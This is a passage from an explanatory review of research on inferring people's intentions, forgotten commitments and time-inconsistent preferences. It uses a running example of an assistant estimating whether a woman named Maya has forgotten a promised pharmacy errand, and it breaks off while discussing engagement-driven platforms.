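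In the first experiment, 50 students at Zhejiang University played ten rounds. They knew that each step had a 10% chance of a drift pushing the character off course. In the last round, as soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game deliberately pushed the character one square the opposite way, leaving the rival restaurant two steps nearer. Switching was the efficient choice, but 35 of the 50 players kept going to their original restaurant. The program never kept going to its original restaurant in 50 simulated runs. No players reported noticing anything unusual about the round. Across all the rounds, players who took longer to show which restaurant they were heading for were more likely to stick with it.

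A second experiment tested whether people would avoid a path that kept the rival restaurant within reach. Twenty students played 289 rounds on maps with barriers, and many of the maps had a crossroads. One path led efficiently to only one restaurant, while the other could lead to either, and the expected reward was the same. The researchers varied the number of steps before the crossroads. They then repeated the test online with 31 people. Another 30 people played on maps with the same barriers but with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths could lead to either restaurant.

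| Test | People | People's choices | Program's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the original restaurant after a push that left the rival nearer | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Returned to the original restaurant after a push that left both equally far | 20 | 95% | 55% |
| Took the single-restaurant path after four steps | 20 | 86% | No preference |
| Took the single-restaurant path after four steps, online | 31 | 64% | No preference |
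| Took the single-restaurant path at the very start, online | 31 | 34% | No preference |

Players therefore tended to keep their options open at first and close them off after they had time to choose. On the maps where both paths stayed open, they showed no preference either early or late, so the shape of the barriers did not cause this pattern.

In a third game, 20 people collected dots on a map that always had two. Whenever a player reached one, a new one appeared elsewhere. When the new dot and the remaining old one were equally far away, players favoured the old one by odds of about four to three. They chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps farther. They also set off towards old dots about a twentieth of a second sooner. This suggests that players had often settled on their next destination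 before they reached the current one, though they usually gave it up for a much closer dot.

### Could it be only the cost of changing course?

Effort and habit could explain many of these results without commitment. Changing course takes effort because a player has to abandon one route and plan another. In the deliberate-drift round, carrying on took only two extra steps, so anyone who found replanning more bothersome than two key presses would have carried on. Replanning involved no such effort for the comparison program, so the difference between it and the players doesn't rule out this explanation. Players may also have formed a habit of ignoring drifts, because in the first nine rounds the original restaurant was usually still the better choice after one.

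The crossroads results are harder to explain this way. Both paths led to the player's chosen restaurant equally efficiently, so neither required a switch. Cheng and colleagues consider whether the open path takes more thought because the player has to keep comparing two destinations. If so, players should have preferred the single-restaurant path from the start, but the online group initially avoided it. A simple rule of picking a restaurant at random and sticking to it doesn't explain the preference for the single-restaurant path either, because the open path leads to the chosen restaurant just as well.

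In a later paper, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of having company. They repeated the deliberate-drift round in four settings, with 50 people in each. Of the people who played alone in a private room, 56% kept to their original restaurant, compared with 92% of those who played alongside another person, 88% of those who played alongside a program they took for a person, and 86% of those who played while someone sat in the room reading a book. The players' tasks were independent, and nobody had asked them to be consistent.

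If the burden of replanning depended only on the map, it would have been the same in all four settings. The reader's presence didn't make people play worse in general, since they wasted about half a step on average in the ordinary rounds, the same as people playing alone. But changing one's mind in front of others may be embarrassing, and a sceptic can count embarrassment as part of the burden of switching. These experiments can't show whether company strengthens the commitment or adds to that burden. The figure for people playing alone is also uncertain. It was 70% in the first paper and 56% in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance with 50 people in each group.

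The same research group has a more specific explanation. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, propose that people act as if an imagined observer were trying to work out their intentions. Their model starts by valuing both restaurants equally. After each move, it uses inverse planning on its own path to estimate which destination an observer would infer. Once one destination looks sufficiently more likely than the other, the model chooses between them in proportion to their probabilities and ignores the other's reward. From then on it maximises

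r = r_intention + α × r_declaration

where r_intention is the reward for reaching the chosen restaurant, r_declaration is a bonus for moves that make the choice clear to an observer, and α sets the size of that bonus.

The model's choices at the crossroads correlated with people's at 0.98, although the researchers had fitted α and the commitment threshold to those same human choices. With the same settings, the model returned to its original restaurant after 90% of deliberate pushes, compared with 55% for a version without commitment. But before it commits, the model rates the two paths equally, so it doesn't explain why the online players avoided the single-restaurant path at the start. The results show that imagining an observer could produce much of this behaviour, but not that people actually imagine one.

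All of these games were short and had low stakes. Players could see both restaurants throughout, so the results don't show how well people stick to an intention over an eight-hour day of desk work.

### Private resolutions and promises

Players in these games were free to change their minds because they hadn't promised anyone that they would reach a particular restaurant. *Are Intentions Reasons?* (Broome, 2001) defends the view that someone with a private intention must either act on it or deliberately give it up, and doesn't need a reason to give it up. If Maya plans to swim after work and forgets, she has failed to do something she still intended to do, but she hasn't failed if she decides at 17:20 that she would rather not swim.

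Only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it, as the first section described. So even if Maya's plan to swim feels as firm to her as her promise to her father, she can drop only the plan on her own.

| What happens | Her plan to swim | Her promise to collect the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| She decides she would rather go home | The plan ends | The promise still binds her |
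| Her father tells her not to bother | Nothing changes | The promise ends |
| The pool or the pharmacy closes early | She can drop the plan or choose another day | She should tell him and look for another way to get the tablets |

Many intentions fall in between. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, notes that people feel social pressure to carry out plans they have announced, because others rely on those plans when making their own. If Maya tells her colleagues that she is going swimming, she may feel awkward about going home instead. But she doesn't owe it to them to swim, so she doesn't need their permission to skip it. The experiment with the person reading a book may show a mild form of this pressure, but it doesn't show how people treat a promise. Testing that would require a situation in which someone else is counting on the result.

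Studies of children come closer to this. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello in which one child in each pair received a reward before the other. That child was more likely to keep helping if the two had already been working together. Cheng and colleagues also cite evidence that children form joint commitments by the age of three, but persist with a private goal in a game like the ones above only from about six. If so, people may learn to keep commitments to others before commitments to themselves.

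### What an observer needs to know

An observer can predict people better by knowing what they have already decided as well as what they want now. For example, two players may be pushed onto the same square, equally far from both restaurants, when one had been heading left and the other right. Their positions and present desires are identical, so a model that uses only these can do no better than chance. In the second experiment, an observer who knew each player's earlier choice would have predicted 19 of the 20 players correctly. Knowing that choice helps whether the players were committed or just disliked changing course, since both explanations depend on it.

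A goal-inference model that assumes a single fixed goal would also do well here, because it would infer the goal from the player's first clear move and keep assuming it after the push. It has a crude form of commitment, but only for one task and only for decisions that show in the person's movements, unlike Maya's promise.

Observers can use other evidence to tell a decision from a wish. Malle and Knobe describe three signs that someone is committed: investing in the plan early, giving up alternatives, and accepting that others will think less of them if they don't follow through. They asked college students to choose the best verb for sentences about a woman moving to Europe. When she had already given notice, 84% chose a verb of intention, such as "plans" or "intends", over one of desire, such as "wants" or "hopes". The share fell to 41% when they read only that she would move next year,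 and to 15% when they read that the move was a childhood dream. In Maya's case, similar signs might be putting the prescription form in her bag, turning down a drink, or telling her father "I'll get it today" instead of "I'd like to get it today".

The observer should treat a past decision as evidence about what someone will do, not as a guarantee. In the first experiment, 15 of the 50 players switched, which was the efficient choice. The observer also needs to separately track whether Maya still owes her father the errand, which her walk can't show.

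## How can goal inference be extended to several plans and forgotten obligations?

People sometimes stop pursuing goals they still intend to achieve. A goal-inference model can allow for this only if it represents a person's original goal separately from the goal they are pursuing now. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes this separation to account for everyday errors such as misspelling a word or locking oneself out of the house. The model doesn't cover forgetting, but a designer could use the same separation to add it.

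### The original goal and the current one

The model builds on Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the algorithm for people who plan only a few steps ahead. Its main equations describe how a person's goals, plans and actions arise:

g₀ ~ P(g₀)

gₜ ~ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀)

pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

The symbol ~ means the model draws the item on the left at random, using the probabilities on the right. The person's original goal is g₀. At step t, gₜ is the goal they are pursuing, pₜ is their plan, aₜ is their action, and sₜ is the state of the world. Two other equations describe how actions change the world and how errors get into what the observer sees.

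The older models lacked the goal transition in the second line. At each step, the person has a fixed probability of switching from the original goal to a corrupted version of it, or from a corrupted version back to the original. Otherwise, the current goal carries over. The third line works as in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, except that the person plans towards the current goal. In the fourth, they usually take the planned action but occasionally take a different one by accident. The observer tries to infer the original goal, g₀, so a temporary mix-up doesn't count as a change of goal.

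The model therefore has separate explanations for mistakes that can look alike. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home and turns back for their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might attribute it to a stray movement. If they turn back at the bus stop, they seem more likely to have planned the trip without thinking of the keys.

When the animations in both experiments paused partway, people chose the goals that seemed most likely. The first experiment used the three-gem maze game from the tests of Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Some of its 16 routes included accidental steps, backtracking or moves that made the player's own goal unreachable. The researchers analysed answers from 18 of the 20 people they recruited. Their model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with people's average judgements, more strongly than the Boltzmann-rational model's estimates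 did.

On one route, for example, the player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, when it should have collected two more keys first, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, people were confident that the player wanted the red gem, and the new model also gave that goal a high probability. The Boltzmann model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, which was now the only one the player could reach without a key. It assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, so it tends to treat a blunder as a sensible step towards another goal.

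The goals in the maze were too simple for a player to confuse, so the researchers modelled corrupted goals only in the second experiment, where a player stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the participants, 27 of whom were included in the analysis out of 32. In one animation, the player builds "paer". Once all four letters were in the stack, participants concluded that the player meant to spell "pear", and the new model gave the same result. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

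The new model fit best overall in both experiments, but not for every kind of mistake. Simpler models did slightly better on accidental actions, for example. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block game, probably because the player needed only one or two moves to undo them. The researchers had fitted each model to the same human judgements, but the ranking held for most settings.

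They also asked people whether the player had made a mistake in the last two animations. When the player had, 81% noticed in the maze and 70% in the block game. So people can often infer the right goal without noticing that anything went wrong. An assistant meant to catch lapses has to recognise the lapse as well as the goal.

A designer could apply the model to Maya by treating "get home with the prescription" as her original goal and "get home" as her current goal. Forgetting would then be a corruption that deletes part of a goal. An observer can recover "pear" from "paer" because all the letters are still there, but Maya's walk to the station gives no hint of the prescription. The observer could learn about it only from another source, such as the conversation at breakfast.

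### Several plans in progress

Alanqary and colleagues still model only one goal at a time, but people have many in a normal day. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first presented in 1999) shows how an observer can follow several plans whose steps are mixed together.

The observer starts with a library of plans, each with its steps and the order in which they must happen. It assumes that the person adopts a set of these plans at the outset. The "pending set" contains every action the person could take next for any of those plans. Taking an action removes it from the pending set and adds any steps it makes possible. The observer infers which sets of plans could have produced the actions it sees.

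In one example, an operator on a space station opens an access panel and then checks the temperature. Opening the panel is the first step in one plan for increasing power and one plan for raising the oxygen level, while checking the temperature belongs only to a plan for warming the station. The model gives the warming plan a probability of 1 and the other two 0.66 each. These add up to more than 1 because the operator may have all three goals at once. If the assistant also allows Maya several goals, evidence that she is catching a train no longer has to make a trip to the pharmacy seem less likely, as it did when the assistant had to choose a single goal for her.

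In the model, the steps an operator doesn't take are also evidence about their goals. Suppose the operator opens the panel and starts a generator. This completes the power plan but leaves one step in the oxygen plan, and each goal has a probability of 0.64. If the operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat, the probability of the oxygen goal falls to 0.48 after the first action and 0.31 after the second, because the missing step becomes harder to explain with each action taken instead of it. The probability of the power goal rises to 0.83 over the same two actions.

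Circumstances can also raise or lower the prior. In another example, the operator wants more power only when someone is preparing for a spacewalk, so news of a spacewalk raises the probability of that goal from 0.5 to 1. The conversation at breakfast could likewise raise the probability of a goal involving Maya's prescription, though less decisively.

### Plans that people abandon

Goldman and colleagues' operator never abandons a plan. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, proposed a way to recognise when someone has abandoned one. A patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2007), explains this approach in more detail and describes an elderly patient whose attention wanders partway through taking medication, and who would benefit from a reminder. An observer that can't recognise abandoned plans will also accumulate open ones, and might still predict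 that the patient will finish a sandwich they began making weeks ago.

The direct solution is to consider, after each action, every combination of goals that the person might just have dropped. With n goals there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten goals, and the next action multiplies them again. The patent application avoids this by calculating how surprising it is that a plan has made no progress:

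P(no step towards q from s to t) = (1 − mₛ/|PSₛ|) × … × (1 − mₜ/|PSₜ|)

Here q is a goal, s is the time just after the person last did something for it, and t is the present. |PSᵢ| is the number of actions in the pending set at time i, and mᵢ is the number of those that would advance q. The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to choose any pending action. The observer subtracts the result from 1 to get a score. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the user, the observer treats the goal as abandoned and deletes its remaining steps from the pending set.

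Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that Maya begins filling in a form for the pharmacy and then does five other things. If she could have chosen from four actions each time, one of which was continuing the form, the probability of no progress is 0.75⁵, or 0.24, and the score is 0.76. The patent application treats this score as the probability that she has abandoned the form. Strictly, it is the probability that she would have gone back to the form by now if she still meant to finish it. The probability of abandonment also depends on how often people abandon such forms. If they abandon one in ten, and Maya would have done so before the five other actions, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 0.32 that she has abandoned this one.

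Delayed intentions cause a bigger problem. If the prescription were one of 20 things Maya could do next, and she completed 60 small tasks at her desk, the score would reach 0.95. The observer would probably have concluded that she had abandoned the errand before she could start it. Her work at the desk shouldn't count as evidence of abandonment, because the cue for the errand only arrives when she leaves. Goldman and colleagues mention a possible refinement, making an action more likely the longer it has been pending. That might suit some household chores, but an errand with a cue needs a probability that stays low until the cue arrives and then rises sharply.

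The patent application also treats a plan as abandoned whether someone has postponed it indefinitely or, like the patient with the medication, lost track of it. An assistant for Maya would have to tell these cases apart. Grouping them may do no harm if the only possible response is a reminder to take one's medicine, but it would not work for someone who had good reasons to stop.

In *Detecting Commitment Abandonment by Monitoring Sub-Optimal Steps during Plan Execution*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2017) add the person to whom the commitment is owed. They write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor will bring about the consequent for the creditor if the antecedent holds. Maya is the debtor and her father is the creditor. The antecedent might be that the prescription is ready, and the consequent that he has his tablets.

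Their observer estimates the distance to the consequent after each action and predicts which actions could come next, without needing a library of plans. An action counts as sub-optimal if the observer didn't predict it and it increases the distance. When the share of such actions exceeds a limit set by the creditor, the observer concludes that the debtor has abandoned the commitment. Maya's father would therefore decide how many wrong turns to tolerate. Enough steps towards the station would exceed his limit, whether Maya had forgotten the prescription or decided not to go. The algorithm also returns "abandoned" if the consequent becomes impossible, which would be unfair to Maya if the pharmacy had closed early while she was waiting outside. Pereira and colleagues leave interleaved plans for future work.

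### A record for each commitment

A designer could combine these methods by replacing the single goal with a set of records, one for each commitment. Maya's might include these two, with illustrative times:

| Part of the record | Prescription | Swim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Collect it and take it to her father | Swim at the local pool |
| Cue | Leaving work | Leaving work |
| Deadline | 18:00 | 21:00 |
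| Person owed | Her father | Nobody |
| Status | In mind, forgotten, dropped or done | In mind, forgotten, dropped or done |

A commitment is "in mind" if Maya will act on it when the cue arrives, without help. It is "forgotten" if she has not given it up but won't act on it unless something reminds her. It is "dropped" if she has decided against it or the other person has released her, and "done" if she has fulfilled it. The assistant usually can't observe the status, so it stores a probability for each one. If Maya postpones the errand until tomorrow, the assistant should change the cue and the deadline, but the errand can stay "in mind".

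The entry for the person owed matters most when Maya drops a plan. The assistant can close the record for the swim, but it has to keep the one for the prescription open unless her father has released her from the obligation.

The assistant can then update the statuses with one formula:

P(status | actions, messages) ∝ P(status) × P(actions | plans in mind) × P(messages | status)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula leaves out the division by the total. P(status) is the probability the assistant gave each status beforehand, taking into account how often Maya forgets or drops errands like this. The middle term is ordinary inverse planning, except that it uses only the commitments Maya has in mind. The last term is the probability, given each status, that the assistant would find the messages it found, or find none. The formula assumes that the messages and actions are independent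 once the status is known.

Each part of this model has a published precedent. Alanqary and colleagues separate the original goal from the current one, Goldman and colleagues handle interleaved plans, and Pereira and colleagues include the person owed. The model's use of messages resembles that in CLIPS, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues multiply the probability of a person's words by the probability of their actions. CLIPS gives silence the same probability under every goal, so silence doesn't favour one goal over another. In Maya's case, silence should favour forgetting, because she is more likely to send a message about an errand she has dropped than about one she has forgotten. No published system seems to combine all these parts.

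An early system, Autominder, came fairly close to handling several plans and forgotten obligations. *A Plan-Based Personalized Cognitive Orthotic* (McCarthy and Pollack, 2002) describes part of this software, which was designed for a robot that would live with an elderly person and remind them of daily activities. Autominder stored the person's plans with their time limits and used sensors to estimate the probability that an activity had started or ended. For example, if the person went to the kitchen around their usual dinner time, they were probably starting dinner. Autominder chose which activities needed a reminder based on how important they were and how likely the person was to forget them.

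McCarthy and Pollack planned to estimate that likelihood from the person's habits. Their imaginary user, Rose, usually remembers her medicine in the morning but often forgets it in the afternoon. They had not yet built the component that would learn such patterns.

Newer systems are better at storing one-off commitments. ProMemAgent, from Xu and colleagues, attaches possible cues to each fact it stores and looks for later events that change or resolve that fact. It links two events only if the later one contains explicit evidence of the connection. It then decides whether to help, but doesn't estimate the probability that the person has forgotten. *Memory That Looks Forward* (Groff, 2026) keeps commitments in an explicit ledger, each with a date or a triggering event. In 53 test tasks where the commitment had already been resolved, the ledger never wrongly gave a memory extra weight.

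Researchers may not always have to choose the parts of such a model by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes which mental variables to include, such as beliefs and goals, and adjusts the model before using it for inverse planning. A similar system could perhaps add the status of a commitment when relevant, but it would still need evidence that differs depending on that status.

### Maya's turn, with the promise included

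Suppose the assistant heard Maya's promise at breakfast. As she leaves work, it assigns a probability of 0.70 that she has the errand in mind, 0.15 that she has forgotten it, and 0.15 that she has dropped it or already done it. As before, the numbers are illustrative. For brevity, the example omits the possibility that she has postponed the errand.

She then turns towards the station. If she has the errand in mind, the probability of this turn is 0.12, as it was for someone going to the pharmacy in the earlier example. She might need the cash machine at the station first, or she might have taken a wrong turn. If she has forgotten the errand, dropped it or already done it, she is just going home, so the probability is 0.88.

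| Status | Before the turn | Probability of the turn | After the turn | After finding no message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In mind | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Forgotten | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Dropped or done | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives 0.084, 0.132 and 0.132, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities after the turn. The assistant now has good reason to doubt that Maya is going to the pharmacy. But it still cannot tell whether she has forgotten the errand or has dropped or done it, because these two explanations are equally likely.

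The assistant then searches her messages and receipts. Suppose that dropping or doing the errand leaves a trace 60% of the time, such as a text from her father telling her not to bother, and that having it in mind or forgetting it leaves none. The assistant finds nothing, which has a probability of 0.4 if she has dropped or done the errand and 1 otherwise. It therefore multiplies 0.132, the product for "dropped or done", by 0.4 and leaves the other two products unchanged. After rescaling, forgetting has a probability of 0.49 and is the most likely explanation.

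Finding no trace is weaker evidence when the search is less thorough. If the assistant could see only half of the places where a trace might be, it would find one 30% of the time instead of 60%. The probability that she had forgotten would then be 0.43, and the probability that she had dropped the errand or done it would be 0.30. An assistant that assumed it could see everything would be too confident that she had forgotten.

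The 60% figure also combines two different situations. A visit to the pharmacy usually produces a receipt or a card payment, but people can change their minds without telling anyone. Suppose Maya is equally likely to have done the errand or dropped it, and the assistant would find a trace 90% of the time if she had done it and 30% of the time if she had dropped it. The average is still 60%, but after an empty search the probability is only 0.02 that she has done the errand and 0.17 that she has dropped it. The search has almost ruled out a lunchtime visit, but it provides little evidence about whether she privately changed her mind.

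The patent application addresses a related problem, actions that happen unseen. Its method gives each type of action a false negative rate, which is the share of occurrences that the sensors miss, and multiplies an explanation's probability by this rate for every unseen action it requires. The user sets a limit on how unlikely these gaps can be. An assistant could learn the rate for pharmacy visits by checking past receipts against what Maya had told it. It could hardly learn a rate for unspoken decisions this way, because it would have no record of the ones it missed.

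### Why Maya's walk can't show that she forgot

Bayes' rule can be written as a ratio, which makes the difficulty easier to see:

P(forgotten | walk) / P(dropped | walk) = P(forgotten) / P(dropped) × P(walk | forgotten) / P(walk | dropped)

The last fraction is 1 because Maya acts on the plans she has in mind, and these are the same whether she has forgotten the errand or dropped it. The walk therefore does not change the ratio. If she turned towards the station again at a second corner, with the same probabilities as at the first, the probability that she had the errand in mind would be 0.04, and the probabilities that she had forgotten it or dropped it would each be 0.48. The assistant would be nearly certain that she was not going to the pharmacy, but no surer whether she had forgotten the errand or dropped it.

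A better camera or a more accurate value of β would not change this, because the prior alone determines how likely forgotten is relative to dropped or done. If the assistant had begun with 0.05 for forgotten and 0.25 for dropped or done, the same turn would have raised these to 0.13 and 0.63. Two assistants with different priors could see the same walk and reach opposite conclusions, and nothing later in the walk would show which was right.

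Behaviour helps distinguish the two statuses when they lead to different actions. If Maya passes a pharmacy sign, stops, and hurries back the way she came, she had probably forgotten and has just remembered. But by then she doesn't need the assistant. Participants in Alanqary and colleagues' study often had this kind of evidence, because players in the animations corrected many of their mistakes while participants were still watching. A reminder could also distinguish the two statuses, since Maya is more likely to turn back if she had forgotten, but whether to send one is a separate decision. Until something prompts her, the assistant has to rely on records and what it knows about how often she forgets.

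For the same reason, the assistant may have trouble learning how often Maya forgets. Suppose it looks back over a year of errands and finds 40 that she never ran. Unless she said why, it can't tell how many she forgot and how many she decided against. It would need some cases where the reason was clear, such as when she apologised for forgetting or wrote to cancel. Those cases may not be typical, because people are more likely to mention a lapse that caused trouble.

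### Keeping track of many commitments

With four possible statuses for each commitment, five commitments have 1,024 combinations, ten have more than a million, and twenty have about a trillion. The assistant can't always consider the commitments separately, because the same action can be evidence about several of them. If Maya has to go to both the pharmacy and a supermarket, her route depends on whether she has one or both in mind, and on which she means to visit first.

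The planner doesn't need a separate plan for every combination of commitment states, because forgotten, dropped and done commitments all have the same effect on her route. It needs only two cases for each commitment, depending on whether she has it in mind, which reduces the total from 4ᵏ to 2ᵏ for k commitments. The cues reduce it further. If three of her twenty commitments are due this evening, there are eight cases to plan for, and the other seventeen commitments can wait until their cues arrive or they come up in a message.

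*Multiagent Intention Recognition and Progression* (2023) presents a method for recognising several goals that another agent is pursuing at once, without an exponential increase in computation. Agents that used it performed about as well as agents that knew the others' goals from the start. But all of those goals were active, so the method was not tested on finding forgotten ones.

Even a single case can be too much to calculate exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an exact answer would require adding up the probabilities of the vast number of ways a person could form and revise their plans. Sequential Inverse Plan Search avoids this by using a limited number of weighted guesses, known as particles. In a model of commitments, each particle would contain a status for every commitment and a partial plan for the ones the person has in mind.

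With 1,000 particles, Maya's prescription would be in mind in about 700, forgotten in 150, and dropped or done in 150. After her turn, each of the 700 would have a weight of 0.12 and each of the other 300 a weight of 0.88. The algorithm then checks whether too few particles hold most of the weight. A common measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 500, so the particles are roughly as informative as 500 equally weighted ones. If this number is below a set limit, the algorithm draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights. The prescription would then be in mind in about 240 particles, forgotten in about 380, and dropped or done in about 380.

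Most of the saving comes from extending plans only when necessary, so for most steps only a few particles need planning. The number of particles can also be fairly small. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 per possible goal, for a total of 300 in the maze and 500 in the block game, and averaged ten runs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that CLIPS could also use particles when there are too many goals to check.

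The main risk is that unlikely combinations disappear. If Maya had an independent 0.15 chance of forgetting each of three errands, only about three particles in 1,000 would represent her having forgotten all of them, and the algorithm could easily lose these when it draws a new set. When Sequential Inverse Plan Search brings back lost goals, it favours those close to the person's current position. That makes sense for someone approaching their goal, but a forgotten errand may lie in the opposite direction, like Maya's pharmacy. An assistant would therefore do better to look for lost possibilities in its records of commitments that are due.

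Adding particles would make rare combinations easier to keep and the estimates more precise. But it would not make one of the two probabilities of 0.38 after Maya's turn higher than the other, because they are equal in the exact calculation too.

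## How can an assistant learn preferences that change or conflict over time?

The records in the previous section cover commitments that Maya remembers, has forgotten, has dropped or has done. But she could remember the prescription at 17:20 and, with the station in view, want to go straight home. If she catches the train, she may have wanted to run the errand all along but thought the pharmacy closed at 20:00. Her preferences may be time-inconsistent, and so may reverse again once she is home. Or she may have changed her mind for good. The table shows which option she would choose at each time if she remembered both options and knew the facts.

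| What happened | At breakfast | At 17:20 | At 21:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She failed to act on a stable preference | Errand | Errand | Errand |
| Her preference reversed near the moment of choice | Errand | Train | Errand |
| She changed her mind | Errand | Train | Train |

If she has the closing time wrong, the assistant only has to tell her the right one. That wouldn't help with a reversal, because she already knows what she is giving up. She would have needed help earlier, such as an offer at lunchtime to have the tablets delivered. If she has changed her mind, the assistant should update its estimate of what she wants, but her promise still stands.

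### Why a preference can reverse without new information

People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Hyperbolic discounting is a common model of this:

V = R / (1 + k × d)

In the formula V = R/(1 + kd), V is what a reward is worth to a person now, R is its value when it arrives, d is the delay, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example with d in days and k equal to 1. A person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow values them at 100 and 55, so they take the $100. If the same choice lies 30 days ahead, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, and they prefer to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100, although the offer is the same. Few people are this impatient, but a k of 0.2 produces the same reversal.

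Maya's preference could reverse this way within one day. For illustration, the early train is worth 6 to her when she boards at 17:30, and her father having his tablets is worth 10 when she reaches him at 18:50. The delay is in hours, and k is again 1.

| Time | Value of the train | Value of the tablets | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 0.57 | 0.85 | Errand |
| 16:30 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Neither |
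| 17:20 | 5.14 | 4.00 | Train |

If she discounted exponentially, by the same percentage for every hour of delay, the ratio between the two values would stay the same all day, so her preference would never reverse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an older proof that only exponential discounting guarantees this.

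How a person responds to a coming preference reversal depends on whether they expect it. Skalse and Abate describe a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. Exercising then has a reward of −16, followed one step later by benefits worth 30. With k at 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start and seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

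A "naive" person doesn't foresee this, so they buy the membership and never use it. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and doesn't buy the membership. A "resolute" person keeps to the preferences they had at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise, much as a committed person would. If Maya were naive, she would make her promise at breakfast in good faith and then break it. If she were sophisticated, she might ask the pharmacy to deliver, or leave work by the door that doesn't face the station.

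### Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

The inverse planning models described earlier treat mistakes as random noise or short-sighted planning. If a person regularly gives in to temptation, these models can infer that the person wants whatever tempts them. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

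Their solution is to include the reversal in the model of how people plan:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

EU(s, a, d) is the expected value of taking action a in situation s after a delay d, and U(s, a) is the immediate value of that action. The last term adds what the person expects to gain from the next situation, s′, and their next action, a′. The person is again Boltzmann-rational.

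Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner assumes their later self will discount from today's point of view, with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated planner knows their later self will choose with a delay of zero, as everyone does when the moment arrives.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to whole descriptions of a person. Each description includes what the person values, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. The observer infers all of these together because different combinations can explain the same choices.

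In the researchers' example, a diner takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café and goes into a donut shop on the way. If the choice wasn't just noise and the diner knew what was open, the model infers a naive planner who values the café more than the donuts, but not much more. Someone who valued the café far more would have walked past the shop. Another diner takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, which suggests a sophisticated planner. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, this diner may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

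Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and had chosen the café on two earlier trips. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation on the direct route and avoided it on the longer one. In the second, people lacked this background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the direct route and 40 for the longer one. False beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation, both in their answers and in the model.

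In the third experiment, 50 people saw a diner go to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The result shows that people don't simply count choices, but the margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The diners were also fictional, so the experiments can show whether the model agrees with human observers, but not whether either would be right about a real person.

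Other researchers have since applied this approach to different human limits. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who plans well but whose memory decays, so that their beliefs become inaccurate. They infer how limited the memory is from the person's actions in a navigation task. Memory decay is closer to Maya's forgotten errand than hyperbolic discounting is. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what a driver pays attention to from how they drive. They tested their method on artificial drivers in scenes from real traffic. In both cases, the researchers had to decide in advance what kind of limit to look for.

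### When a platform treats engagement as preference

Many online platforms choose content by inferring what people want from what they click on or watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

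Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. After each item, such as a post or video, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. The average item is worth v to system 2 while it remains interested, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. The expected results of a visit are:

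Benefit to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

Items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the part after system 2 wants to stop but system 1 keeps going. System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table uses illustrative numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

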